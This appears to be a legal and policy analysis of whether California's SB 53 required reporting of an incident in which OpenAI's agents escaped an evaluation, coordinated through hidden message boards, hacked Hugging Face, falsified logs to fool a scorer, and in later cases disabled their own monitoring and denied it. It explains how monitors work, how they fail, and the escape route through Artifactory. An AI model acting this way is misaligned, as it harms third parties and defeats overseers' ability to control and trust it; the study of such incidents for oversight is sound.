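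The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case on 4 August. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic noted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that this time the model had been given internet access deliberately, so better isolation alone would not have solved the problem.

### What was public by 21 August

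The outline of the incident was public by the time OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Hugging Face had followed its notice with a 23-page technical account, which Fortune (2026) covered in late July. On 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI described the break-in to its own systems and the message boards that agents had been using since May.

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, five days after its request to California. The METR and Redwood review, published the same day, supplied the number of agents and the evidence that they were mostly trying to fool a scorer. OpenAI's report drew attention for several warning signs that the company had missed or failed to act on. Axios focused on these in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI probably knew most of this when it wrote to California, since the outside reviewers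 had finished their last visit on 16 August. It has not yet fully explained how it trained the internal model, and in its August report it said it was still reviewing why the early signs had not led to a faster response.

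## Why did SB 53 not require the incident to be reported?

The Hugging Face incident injured nobody, and most of SB 53's reporting rules apply only when somebody dies or is injured. Only one of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, a model's deception of its developer, can count before any harm occurs. That category has so many conditions that OpenAI could reasonably conclude it did not apply. Cal OES also took the view that OpenAI had no duty to report.

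*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) examined the four categories and reached a similar conclusion, with some doubt about the deception category. In August, OpenAI and its outside reviewers published findings that strengthen the case for deception but do not settle it.

| Category | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, a frontier model's weights | Agents took credentials, data and code | Death or bodily injury, and any sign that the agents took a frontier model's weights |
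| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | Models left their test environment and acted on the internet for days | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and falsified some logs | Arguably, a material increase in catastrophic risk; possibly, deception aimed at OpenAI |

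The agents' conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk quite well, since they carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, but the damage was far too small. The law covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". That risk is one of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it did not materialise when a company lost some credentials, data and code.

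SB 53 does not define "loss of control". John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told legislators in August that the phrase has both technical and legal meanings, and that whether it applies depends on several factors, including whether a model is still pursuing the objective it was given and whether humans could contain it. He declined to classify the incident before OpenAI had finished its investigation, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Most people would call it a loss of control because OpenAI's agents roamed the internet for days without the company's knowledge, although OpenAI could argue that they never stopped pursuing a good score on their test. The dispute has no legal effect here because nobody was injured.

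All four categories also require a frontier model. Arnold and Llerena treated both of OpenAI's models as frontier models, but this requirement could matter in other cases. At the same hearing, Anthropic's Kyla Guru said that one of the models involved in her company's own intrusions was not a frontier model, and she asked whether the computing threshold should be lower. SB 53 encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving less powerful models but does not require them to.

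### The amendment that required actual harm

An earlier draft of SB 53 set a lower threshold for reporting incidents. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that legislators had limited "certain categories" of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". The enacted law has such limits in its categories for model weights and loss of control. If loss of control had counted without an injury, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' escape within 15 days of discovering it. The July 2025 draft also sent incident reports to the Attorney General, who enforces the law, according to an earlier analysis by the committee, while the final version sends them to Cal OES.

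The harm requirement fits poorly with the law's stated purposes. The California Legislature wrote in its opening findings that incident reports would help the government respond if models developed advanced capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public". The committee also hoped the system would catch potential harms before they became catastrophes. If reports are required only after an injury, the system can do this only when a smaller disaster happens first.

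Legislators may have expected to learn about risks before release from the confidential summaries of internal-use assessments that companies send to Cal OES. The committee pointed to these summaries for such risks, while the findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment. But the incident rules do not exclude unreleased models, and the reporting form includes a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use.

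### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The deception category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The behavior must occur outside certain evaluations and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

In July there was little evidence of deception. The agents had broken through technical barriers, but that alone does not show deception. Arnold and Llerena noted that the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside review by METR and Redwood Research, which Greenblatt summarised in August, found that agents had tried to trick an automated scorer into accepting cheated answers, partly by tampering with logs.

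This looks like deception, and a scorer that checks for cheating is arguably part of a developer's monitoring. However, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents were trying to fool a safeguard that they wrongly believed was there. SB 53 does not specify whether that counts. In addition, the agents' stated target was the scorer, not people.

Arnold and Llerena thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to prove. Better hacking skills make a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in AI models. They considered an incident with limited financial losses and no injuries far from the mass harm the law describes.

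One could reasonably argue that the condition is about risk, so the lack of injuries does not settle whether it was met. Hundreds of agents cooperated in a real attack while their developer failed to notice, which is some evidence of what similar models might do to a hospital or a water system. Under SB 53, courts should also construe the law liberally to serve its purposes. But the law does not define how large an increase in risk is material, or what to compare it with, and the developer has to make the first judgement.

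Arnold and Llerena object to the design of the whole category because officials often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or how much the risk has grown, until they have the kind of information a report is supposed to give them.

### Does the law exclude evaluations?

SB 53 mentions evaluations only in the deception category. If a model escaped during a test and caused an injury, the developer would have to report it as a loss of control. Two news outlets therefore described the law's exclusion too broadly. In late July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stated that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also described the reporting rules as covering incidents outside an evaluation.

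Even in the deception category, the exception covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Here, "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. Researchers do run such tests, and the Assembly committee's analysis described one in which a model due to be replaced inserted its own code into the computer meant for the new version. Without the exception, developers might have to report behavior that testers had deliberately elicited.

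ExploitGym, by contrast, is meant to measure how well models can exploit vulnerable software. Arnold and Llerena argued that the exception probably did not apply, since the test was meant to draw out hacking in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, nobody had planned for an attack on a real company. OpenAI could answer that it had deliberately encouraged hacking, and that hackers get around security controls. But this stretches the wording, because a model can be very good at hacking without deceiving its developer.

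The exception also does not mention training, so it would not cover the events of May, when OpenAI's agents got around their internet restrictions during training. The lack of injury and the uncertainty about whether risk increased are much better reasons for thinking that OpenAI had no duty to report.

### What Cal OES told the Assembly

On 10 August the Assembly's privacy committee and its select committee on cybersecurity held a joint hearing on AI and cyberattacks. CalMatters' automatically generated transcript misattributes some remarks, but the order of the questions and answers makes it clear who said what about SB 53.

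Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the witnesses from OpenAI and Anthropic that no company had met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed, and that it was still "unclear" whether anyone was complying. Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. She more likely meant the size thresholds, because she turned to the definition of loss of control only afterwards, as a "secondary problem". If so, her claim is debatable, since outside estimates put models from OpenAI and xAI above the computing threshold within weeks of the law's passage. She gave no example of a company breaking the law.

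On the next panel, Jonathan Snow, who runs the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, told the committees that the public knew about the recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta because the companies had chosen to disclose them, not because existing legislation required it. Bauer-Kahan asked him whether Cal OES had received any reports through its SB 53 portal. He did not say, but replied that his agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that, as she had mentioned earlier, OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

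Snow's remark was an official statement, but he was partly repeating the legislator's view, and he did not say which category he had considered or what the incident lacked. Press accounts have nonetheless treated the remark as the state's ruling on the incident.

Bauer-Kahan's summary of the law was also inaccurate. She said that a loss of control would have to pose a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. Those figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk, which applies directly to the category for harm from a catastrophic risk and indirectly to the one for deception. A loss of control, or the theft of a model's weights, qualifies if it injures one person. She later listed a "spend threshold" as a condition, but frontier developers must report incidents whatever their revenue.

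Her version makes the law look narrower than it is. If an escaped model had shut down a hospital's computers and this had injured even one patient, the developer would have had to report it. Her mistake doesn't affect whether the Hugging Face incident had to be reported, because that incident caused no injuries.

Bauer-Kahan then asked whether the law gave the state enough information. Snow said Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the Legislature if they needed to change. The agency had briefed AI developers on their reporting duties since the incidents. Seven months after the law took effect, it was still writing its procedures for responding to serious reports.

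Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would have produced. The law requires little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, and OpenAI's technical report of 26 August contained far more. But voluntary disclosure lets a company decide what to reveal and when. According to Mission Local, Reuters in early September linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

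### Could other parts of SB 53 have applied?

OpenAI also has to follow its own published framework, whether or not a reportable incident occurs. If the framework promised to monitor tests like ExploitGym, running the test without monitors may have violated it, depending on the exact wording of the promise. The state could seek a penalty for a violation, but the duty to follow the framework would not by itself have required OpenAI to report the incident promptly.

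Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company is keeping its promises. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the AI policy advocacy group ARI, pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Mission Local reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

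Outsiders could check OpenAI's website for missing risk assessments, but they could not have checked whether its monitors were running during an internal test in July. In September the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes that case, which concerned later releases and not the Hugging Face incident.

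Cal OES could in principle have learned about the risks of OpenAI's research model from the summaries of internal-use assessments it receives. But companies send these summaries only periodically, and the summaries cover assessments of risk, not events. SB 53 also does not specify whether running a model in a test counts as internal use.

Arnold and Llerena also pointed out that if a company must submit the results of its risk assessments, but no law sets a minimum standard for them, it has a reason to do fewer or weaker ones. They were puzzled that some state laws restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, since these may contain the information most relevant to national security. In California, the clause that lets officials pass incident reports to the Legislature or the federal government does not mention the summaries.

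SB 53's transparency reports would not have helped either, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that caused most of the damage. The whistleblower rules might have protected an employee who reported the incident to the Attorney General, but they did not require anyone to report it.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He was running for Congress at the time, which gave him an interest in saying so. The bill's text gives his claim considerable support, but it does not show that the bill would have prevented the attack.

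SB 1047's safety duties would have begun before training, so they would have applied to any model that was large and expensive enough, even if its developer never planned to release it. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits starting in January 2026, six months before the incident. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI ran some tests without its usual monitors, though a yearly audit could easily miss the settings of one test.

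The bill would also have required developers to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours about any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for example because a model had acted autonomously in a way no user had requested. This rule did not require an injury. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack demonstrably increased the risk, much as it could under SB 53's deception category. But it would not have needed to consider whether its agents had been deceptive.

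SB 1047 had a broader exception for evaluations than SB 53 does. According to the California Legislature's summary, the bill would have banned using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but not if the use was exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation". The ExploitGym run might have qualified for this exception, unless leaving out the monitors made the evaluation unreasonable. The exception would not have excused OpenAI from the bill's other duties.

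Other supporters of SB 1047 made more cautious claims for it. Encode's Nathan Calvin told Mission Local that under the bill, California could have started to set up mandatory audits and require companies to take more measures against losses of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Newsom's office answered that the governor had signed SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, said they did not regret it. Khanna still thought federal regulation would be better.

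Wiener had defended SB 53 in July, telling KQED that the law was strong and that he had worked with Newsom to produce a meaningful bill that the governor would sign. The two positions are compatible if SB 53 was the best he could get.

### The case for a narrow reporting rule

Cal OES defended the law's limits in a statement to Mission Local, saying that the Legislature had not meant AI companies to report "every cybersecurity incident" to the state. AI companies, like other companies, deal with stolen passwords and software flaws all the time, and reporting every one would waste the state's time. But the Hugging Face incident was very different, because an AI company's own models had attacked another business without anyone telling them to.

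In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, written before the incident, the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation favored disclosure over technical mandates or state approval before release. It argued that disclosure leaves companies room to experiment and lets legislators base later rules on demonstrated risks. But it worried that reporting could become a formality, with companies sending in quarterly summaries even when nothing had changed, and that useful information could then get lost in "bureaucratic sludge".

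The worry about volume is reasonable, but the number of reports depends on what companies have to report. Arnold and Llerena cited METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, so a duty to report every attempt would produce a great many reports. Intrusions into other organisations' systems are much rarer. Guru told the Assembly that Anthropic had found three in about 141,000 test logs. A rule limited to such intrusions would have added very little paperwork, and each report would have given the state evidence of a demonstrated risk, the kind of evidence Reason Foundation wanted legislators to use.

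A broader reporting duty could also discourage companies from testing their models thoroughly, because finding fewer problems would leave them less to report. To address this, Arnold and Llerena suggested minimum standards for assessments, along with anonymous or combined reports. Where a full report would interfere with the response to an incident, they would let companies send a simple notice first and the details later. They would limit more burdensome disclosures to narrow categories. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who generally support SB 53's approach, also concluded in November that California would need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

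## What would OpenAI's monitoring requirement cover?

OpenAI Global Affairs posted the request on LinkedIn on 21 August 2026. Chase DiFeliciantonio reported it for Politico, according to The Next Web. In the post, OpenAI called SB 53 an "important foundation for frontier AI safety" and asked for the two amendments. It cited recent incidents as a reason to keep the law up to date and offered to work with the Legislature and the governor on the changes. It also explained why it wanted states to adopt compatible rules while Congress had passed none.

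OpenAI's first proposed amendment would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". OpenAI defined these as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise" that party's confidential information, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

OpenAI does not appear to have published statutory language for either amendment. Legislators would have to work out from one sentence who must monitor, how they must do it, and what happens when a monitor finds something. The closest thing to a second draft is *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which described part of the request in different words on 9 September.

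SB 53 does not require monitoring. A large developer must describe in its framework how it responds to critical safety incidents, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on detecting, investigating and reporting them. But each company decides what to commit to in its framework. The amendment would make monitoring compulsory and require developers to look for break-ins that injure nobody, most of which the current incident rules don't cover.

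Encode's Nathan Calvin, who criticised other parts of the post, welcomed its focus on models still in development. He wrote that the idea of a model being dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps to have OpenAI say so, The Next Web reported.

### How the definition works

OpenAI introduced its definition of a serious incident with the word "namely", which suggests that the definition is complete and not just an example. If so, it would exclude many alarming events that don't involve breaking into anyone's systems. For example, a model in training might give expert help with a biological weapon or copy its own weights to a rented server.

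The word "could" broadens the definition, so a developer would have to look for failed attempts and early steps as well as successful break-ins. This makes sense for monitoring, which is much less useful if it detects a break-in only after the data has been taken.

Early steps of this kind occurred before the July attack. On 13 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training used someone's publicly exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. On 26 May, agents in another research project found six more exposed credentials and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay for web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July attack. But a developer monitoring for conduct that could compromise a third party would have had reason to investigate both episodes more than six weeks before the break-in.

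The word "could" may also make the requirement too broad. In a hacking test like ExploitGym, a model is supposed to attack software, and nearly everything it does could get past somebody's security if done on the open internet. If monitors flagged all of it, staff would have thousands of useless alerts to read. The rule would work better if it covered only conduct directed at a real outside system or able to reach one.

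The words "third party" exclude attacks on the developer itself, such as the 19 July break-in at OpenAI's computer cluster. The message boards that agents had built inside OpenAI's systems would not count on their own either, though they helped the agents organise the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's other amendment, on cybersecurity, deals with models that get around internal controls.

The word "and" means the requirement would cover only conduct that could both defeat the security controls and compromise confidential information. Quiroz-Gutierrez paraphrased the two conditions with "or", which would make the rule considerably broader. Requiring both might exclude a model that reads confidential files their owner has left unprotected, or one that damages a system with nothing confidential on it.

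OpenAI's definition might not cover an attack on infrastructure that leaves records untouched. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the Assembly in August that intruders had recently broken into roughly 30 water systems in Minnesota in one night, with no known use of AI, according to the CalMatters transcript. If a model under evaluation did the same and changed only the pump settings, that would be more dangerous than most data breaches. The word "could" in the definition broadens it a little, since an intruder with full control of a computer can usually read whatever is on it.

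Lehane's September wording fixes some of these problems. He wrote that companies should notify affected parties when their models circumvent another organisation's security controls without authorisation and "materially access, alter, or destroy" its protected systems or confidential information. This covers sabotage as well as theft, and it excludes attacks the target has agreed to, such as a security test it has paid for. But Lehane dropped "could", so a failed attempt would no longer count, and companies could argue that "materially" excludes small intrusions too.

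The change makes sense if one definition is for monitoring, which should look for things that might go wrong, and the other is for notifying victims, which a company can do only after something has happened. In the same article, Lehane proposed much broader monitoring than OpenAI had requested in August. He wrote that developers should have to monitor for misaligned behaviour, meaning that a model pursues its objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries. That would include attacks on the developer's own systems. However, he presented this mainly as a standard for the industry to develop, not as an amendment to SB 53.

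### Which real incidents would count?

The table applies the August definition to incidents that AI companies have disclosed or confirmed, and to one hypothetical case, the GitHub post. It assumes that each model was a frontier model in training or under evaluation, which is not certain in every case.

| Incident | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | They took credentials, private data and code |
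| OpenAI's agents break into OpenAI's own cluster | No | No third party |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a company it takes for a fictional target | Yes | It got into a database of several hundred records |
| Claude Mythos 5 uploads malicious software | Yes | It stole credentials and used them to enter a security company's systems |
| Anthropic's research model breaks into an application, then stops | Probably | It got past the controls and could have gone further |
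| A model under test posts to GitHub without permission | Probably not | It need not defeat GitHub's security |
| OpenAI's agents fill a German wiki with messages | Probably not | No known loss of confidential information |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | Probably | The portal belonged to a third party and held data |
| Agents weaken OpenAI's own monitoring | No | No third party |

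OpenAI's definition covers Anthropic's cases, even though Claude had been told it was in a simulation, because the definition depends on a model's actions, not its beliefs or intentions. That makes it easier to apply than SB 53's deception category. But an outside company was running Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI did not specify whether the developer or the tester would have to monitor in such cases. Guru told the Assembly that Anthropic was setting up its own monitoring for any evaluation that connects to the internet. Until that monitoring was in place, Anthropic was running only tests without open internet access.

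If a model under test got onto the internet and posted its work from an ordinary account on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, it would have bypassed its developer's controls but not GitHub's. Even if the post revealed the developer's secrets, those would not be a third party's confidential information. The answer could change if the model logged in with a stranger's password. The requirement would exclude many ordinary break-ins, including some of the steps in the Hugging Face attack, if it were read to mean that using a stolen password satisfies a security control rather than bypassing it.

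The wiki case became public two weeks after OpenAI's post. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

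The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that the incident does not fit neatly into the European code OpenAI has signed, which sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm. It doesn't fit OpenAI's own definition well either. The Next Web also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. They may therefore have known about it when the company proposed a definition that would probably exclude it, although nothing public suggests that the company chose the definition for that reason.

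The Medicare breach happened in June 2026, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The August definition would cover even an incident with minor effects if the agent's conduct could have compromised confidential data. Under Lehane's wording, OpenAI could argue that the access was not material.

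The most awkward omission is the last case in the table. In October, OpenAI described two incidents in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation.

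The August definition would not apply because no third party was harmed, even though a model that weakens its monitors makes every other kind of misconduct harder to find. SB 53's deception category is a closer match because it covers subverting a developer's monitoring, but the case might not meet its condition about catastrophic risk.

### What monitoring involves

OpenAI did not define "monitoring" in the lines of its post that news outlets quoted. The first part of a monitoring system for AI agents is a log of what each agent does, including the commands it runs, the systems it contacts and, where available, its written reasoning. These logs are far too long for people to read. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the Assembly that after the Hugging Face incident, the company and its outside partners had to go through billions of agent actions.

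Software does the first review. OpenAI's monitors examine an agent's reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass security. Other tools look for unusual activity on the network or in user accounts, whatever the agent's reasoning. When a monitor finds something worrying, it alerts staff, who must decide whether the alarm is real and whether to stop the agents.

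OpenAI described its new rules for this last stage in August. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity, and the most severe alerts reach someone on call at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. So OpenAI should be able to stop a dangerous run within about an hour of the monitor's warning. The agents took nearly 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's infrastructure, so stopping them within an hour of a warning could have limited the spread.

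The Next Web had noted that OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor models during training if California rejected the amendment. OpenAI largely answered that question on 26 August. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitors that read the model's reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations where the model can use tools. For models in the more powerful Astra class, the rule also covers all other use with tools.

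A legal duty to monitor could require much less than this. Unless the law specified otherwise, a company might comply by keeping logs that hardly anyone reads, or by running a monitor whose alerts nobody checks on weekends.

### How reliably does monitoring detect misconduct?

Most of the evidence comes from the companies that run the monitors, and much of it is about incidents they already understood. For example, OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have given early warning of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also tested auto-review, a tool in which a second model checks an agent's risky actions before the agent may carry them out. In preliminary experiments with records from the break-in, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. Neither result shows how often the monitors would miss new kinds of misconduct or raise false alarms.

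Another OpenAI case is better evidence because the monitoring worked at the time. OpenAI had an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the company noticed unwanted behaviour that its earlier evaluations had missed. According to its account, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, it paused access, wrote new tests and strengthened the safeguards before letting staff use the model again.

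Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system detected significantly more of the misconduct, and OpenAI rated the remaining failures as low in severity, according to Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*. In one of these, the model tried to run a command that could have shut down several processes. OpenAI reported no major failures in the several weeks after it restored access. This was a short trial of one model, but it shows that monitoring can reveal problems that pre-deployment tests miss.

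A 2025 case at Anthropic is one example, though it involved a released model and human attackers. Guru told the Assembly that in September of that year her team had investigated a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude for an espionage campaign against 30 organisations. The model did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic detected the campaign, shut it down and notified the victims. Developers can therefore sometimes recognise a largely automated attack in their records.

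There is also evidence that monitoring can fail. Anthropic's first search of its test runs missed one of its four break-ins, even though its staff knew what they were looking for. OpenAI found only in hindsight that serious cases of agents sharing information without permission had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind its research model. The October cases show a different problem, since an agent that can weaken its monitors may be hardest to catch when catching it matters most.

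Monitoring also depends on how people respond to alerts. In June, OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym run continue after an alert had led them to the message board. A law that required monitoring but didn't require staff to act on alerts would not have changed that decision.

Other safeguards might be more effective than monitoring. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its assigned task during ExploitGym. Running the model with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. Monitors are still useful for the attacks that remain, and for tests in which a developer deliberately leaves out other safeguards.

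### Would anyone have to report what the monitors find?

The August clause, as quoted in the press, requires monitoring but not reporting. Whether a company had to report an incident it found would depend on where legislators put the new definition. If they added it to SB 53's list of critical safety incidents, the company would have 15 days to report to Cal OES. If they wrote a separate monitoring rule with no link to that list, SB 53 would require a company to tell the state that its model had broken into another business only if the incident also met one of the existing definitions.

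Hugging Face's chief executive had made a more specific request on 3 August, calling for the law to force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, The Next Web reported. Lehane came closer to this in September, when he wrote that OpenAI had advocated in California for "prompt written notice to affected parties". The published quotations from the LinkedIn post don't include that request, so OpenAI may have given officials a fuller proposal than its public one.

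Notifying victims would help, since they may not detect an intrusion themselves, as Anthropic's cases showed. With such notice, the Australian government might have learned of the Medicare breach much sooner. But Lehane set no deadline for notifying victims, and if companies notified only the organisations they had harmed, California would still have to learn about incidents from the victims or the press. Lehane separately supported federal reporting rules for other serious incidents, but OpenAI was still working out which incidents those rules should cover.

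Notifying those affected also depends on good monitoring. OpenAI could not have warned Hugging Face during the attack, because it did not know the attack was happening.

### Who would check the monitoring?

OpenAI did not propose a way to check that companies were monitoring properly, and SB 53 requires no audits. A company that never looked for incidents would have none to report, so its record might look better to outsiders than the record of a company with excellent monitors.

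Lindsay told the Assembly that "we're not here to mark our own homework", and OpenAI invited METR, Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike to examine the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI chose these reviewers, and they began their work after the damage was done. A regular inspection would check, before anything goes wrong, whether the monitors work.

In his September article, Lehane wrote that developers should have to "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". He also endorsed two California bills that could help, both then awaiting the governor's signature. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. He did not propose that California require audits of monitoring, and he preferred that the federal government require independent assessments.

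### Which models and activities would count?

OpenAI asked for monitoring of "frontier models", so the requirement would cover only models above SB 53's computing threshold. Guru questioned that threshold at the August hearing, telling legislators that less capable models were now also "doing dangerous things". If California adopted OpenAI's amendment without changing the threshold, Anthropic would not have to monitor a model like the non-frontier one involved in its own incidents, even during a hacking test with internet access.

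SB 53 also defines a frontier model in the past tense, so a monitoring rule for models in training might not apply until a model had crossed the threshold. This may matter little for pre-training, when a model usually has no tools it could use to attack anything. OpenAI's agents began causing trouble later, during reinforcement learning. But if a model crossed the threshold only near the end of that stage, much of the riskiest training could go unmonitored.

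The clause also covers training and evaluation but not internal use. OpenAI discovered the problems with its long-running model while staff were using it, a stage the amendment would not cover. OpenAI's own policy is broader. The company monitors most internal coding work, and Lehane wrote in September that it was developing a way to monitor internal use systematically.

Legislators could base the rule on what a model can do instead of how much computing power went into it. OpenAI already does this internally when it requires monitoring for any model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That approach would cover a small model that is good at hacking and leave out a large model with no dangerous abilities. But a developer would have to test a model's abilities before knowing whether the rule applied, and that test might itself need monitoring.

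## What would the cybersecurity requirement add?

OpenAI's other amendment would require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, "specifically to prevent frontier models from circumventing internal security controls", as Engadget quoted it. This requirement is meant to stop a model from getting past its developer's defences, while monitoring helps the developer notice misconduct. It would therefore cover some events that the monitoring definition leaves out, such as the 19 July break-in at OpenAI's own computer cluster and the October cases in which agents weakened the company's monitoring. Unlike the monitoring clause, it may also cover internal use, because the "lifecycle" it refers to could include the months when staff use an unreleased model.

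SB 53's current security provision mainly addresses theft. It requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights against "internal or external parties", according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The provision on internal use mentions models that get around oversight, but neither provision requires any particular defence.

OpenAI did not specify how much California should require. Legislators could add a few words to the existing item, so that companies would describe how they protect their development systems as well as their weights, or they could require companies to have certain defences. The word "strengthening" suggests that OpenAI meant the second option, and Quiroz-Gutierrez understood it that way.

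### Why protecting the weights is not enough

Model weights are files, so a company can protect them much as it protects other valuable files, by encrypting them, restricting who can read them and watching for unusually large transfers. A thief has to get past these protections from outside or find an employee willing to help.

A model in training or under test is already inside the developer's systems. The developer has given it a computer, some tools and often login credentials, and has told it to write and run code. Nobody has reported that the agents in the Hugging Face incident took a frontier model's weights, so even perfect protection of the weights would not have stopped them.

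The agents began with Artifactory, a service OpenAI ran to let them install software packages without accessing the internet directly. Many research jobs shared the same Artifactory credentials. OpenAI found that the agents used these credentials to build their first message board, without needing to exploit a vulnerability. They later exploited flaws in Artifactory to make it fetch things from the internet.

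On 9 July one agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. It tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then got around those controls through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI had approved for another purpose.

The closest human equivalent is a dishonest employee, and companies have long experience limiting what employees can access. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which could pass discoveries to each other within minutes. OpenAI concluded that defenders should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or that limited human attention will slow it down.

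Security against thieves and security against models still overlap a good deal, because narrow permissions, strong authentication and separate networks hinder both. A model could also copy its own weights, and it is unclear whether SB 53 would then treat the model as an "internal party".

### What protection could mean at each stage

During pre-training, when a model usually has no tools, theft is still the main concern. The risk changes in reinforcement learning because the model acts on real computers and training rewards any method that works. OpenAI described an agent that had to make a social media post show a particular time but had no tool for setting it. The agent found that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to change the time, and earned its reward. A security hole in a training environment can therefore do lasting harm by teaching the model to look for others.

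Protection at this stage mainly means isolation. The model's code should run in a virtual machine, and at least two independent systems should block its internet access, so that a single mistake does not let it connect. Agents that are supposed to work alone should not share any service where they can leave messages for each other.

Evaluations need at least as much isolation, especially when testers have turned off other safeguards to measure a model's hacking ability. Each test could have its own credentials, which expire when the test ends. Test systems should also be separate from the developer's other systems, so that an escaped model can reach little of value.

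A rule about "internal security controls" might not cover tests run by outside companies. On 29 July, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI that a mistake in its setup had let OpenAI's models reach the internet during a hacking exercise. The fictional target in one test had the same name as a real domain. The rule might not have applied here because the models did not have to circumvent anything to get online and the environment was not OpenAI's. To cover such cases, California would need to add a requirement that developers check the systems of anyone who tests a model for them.

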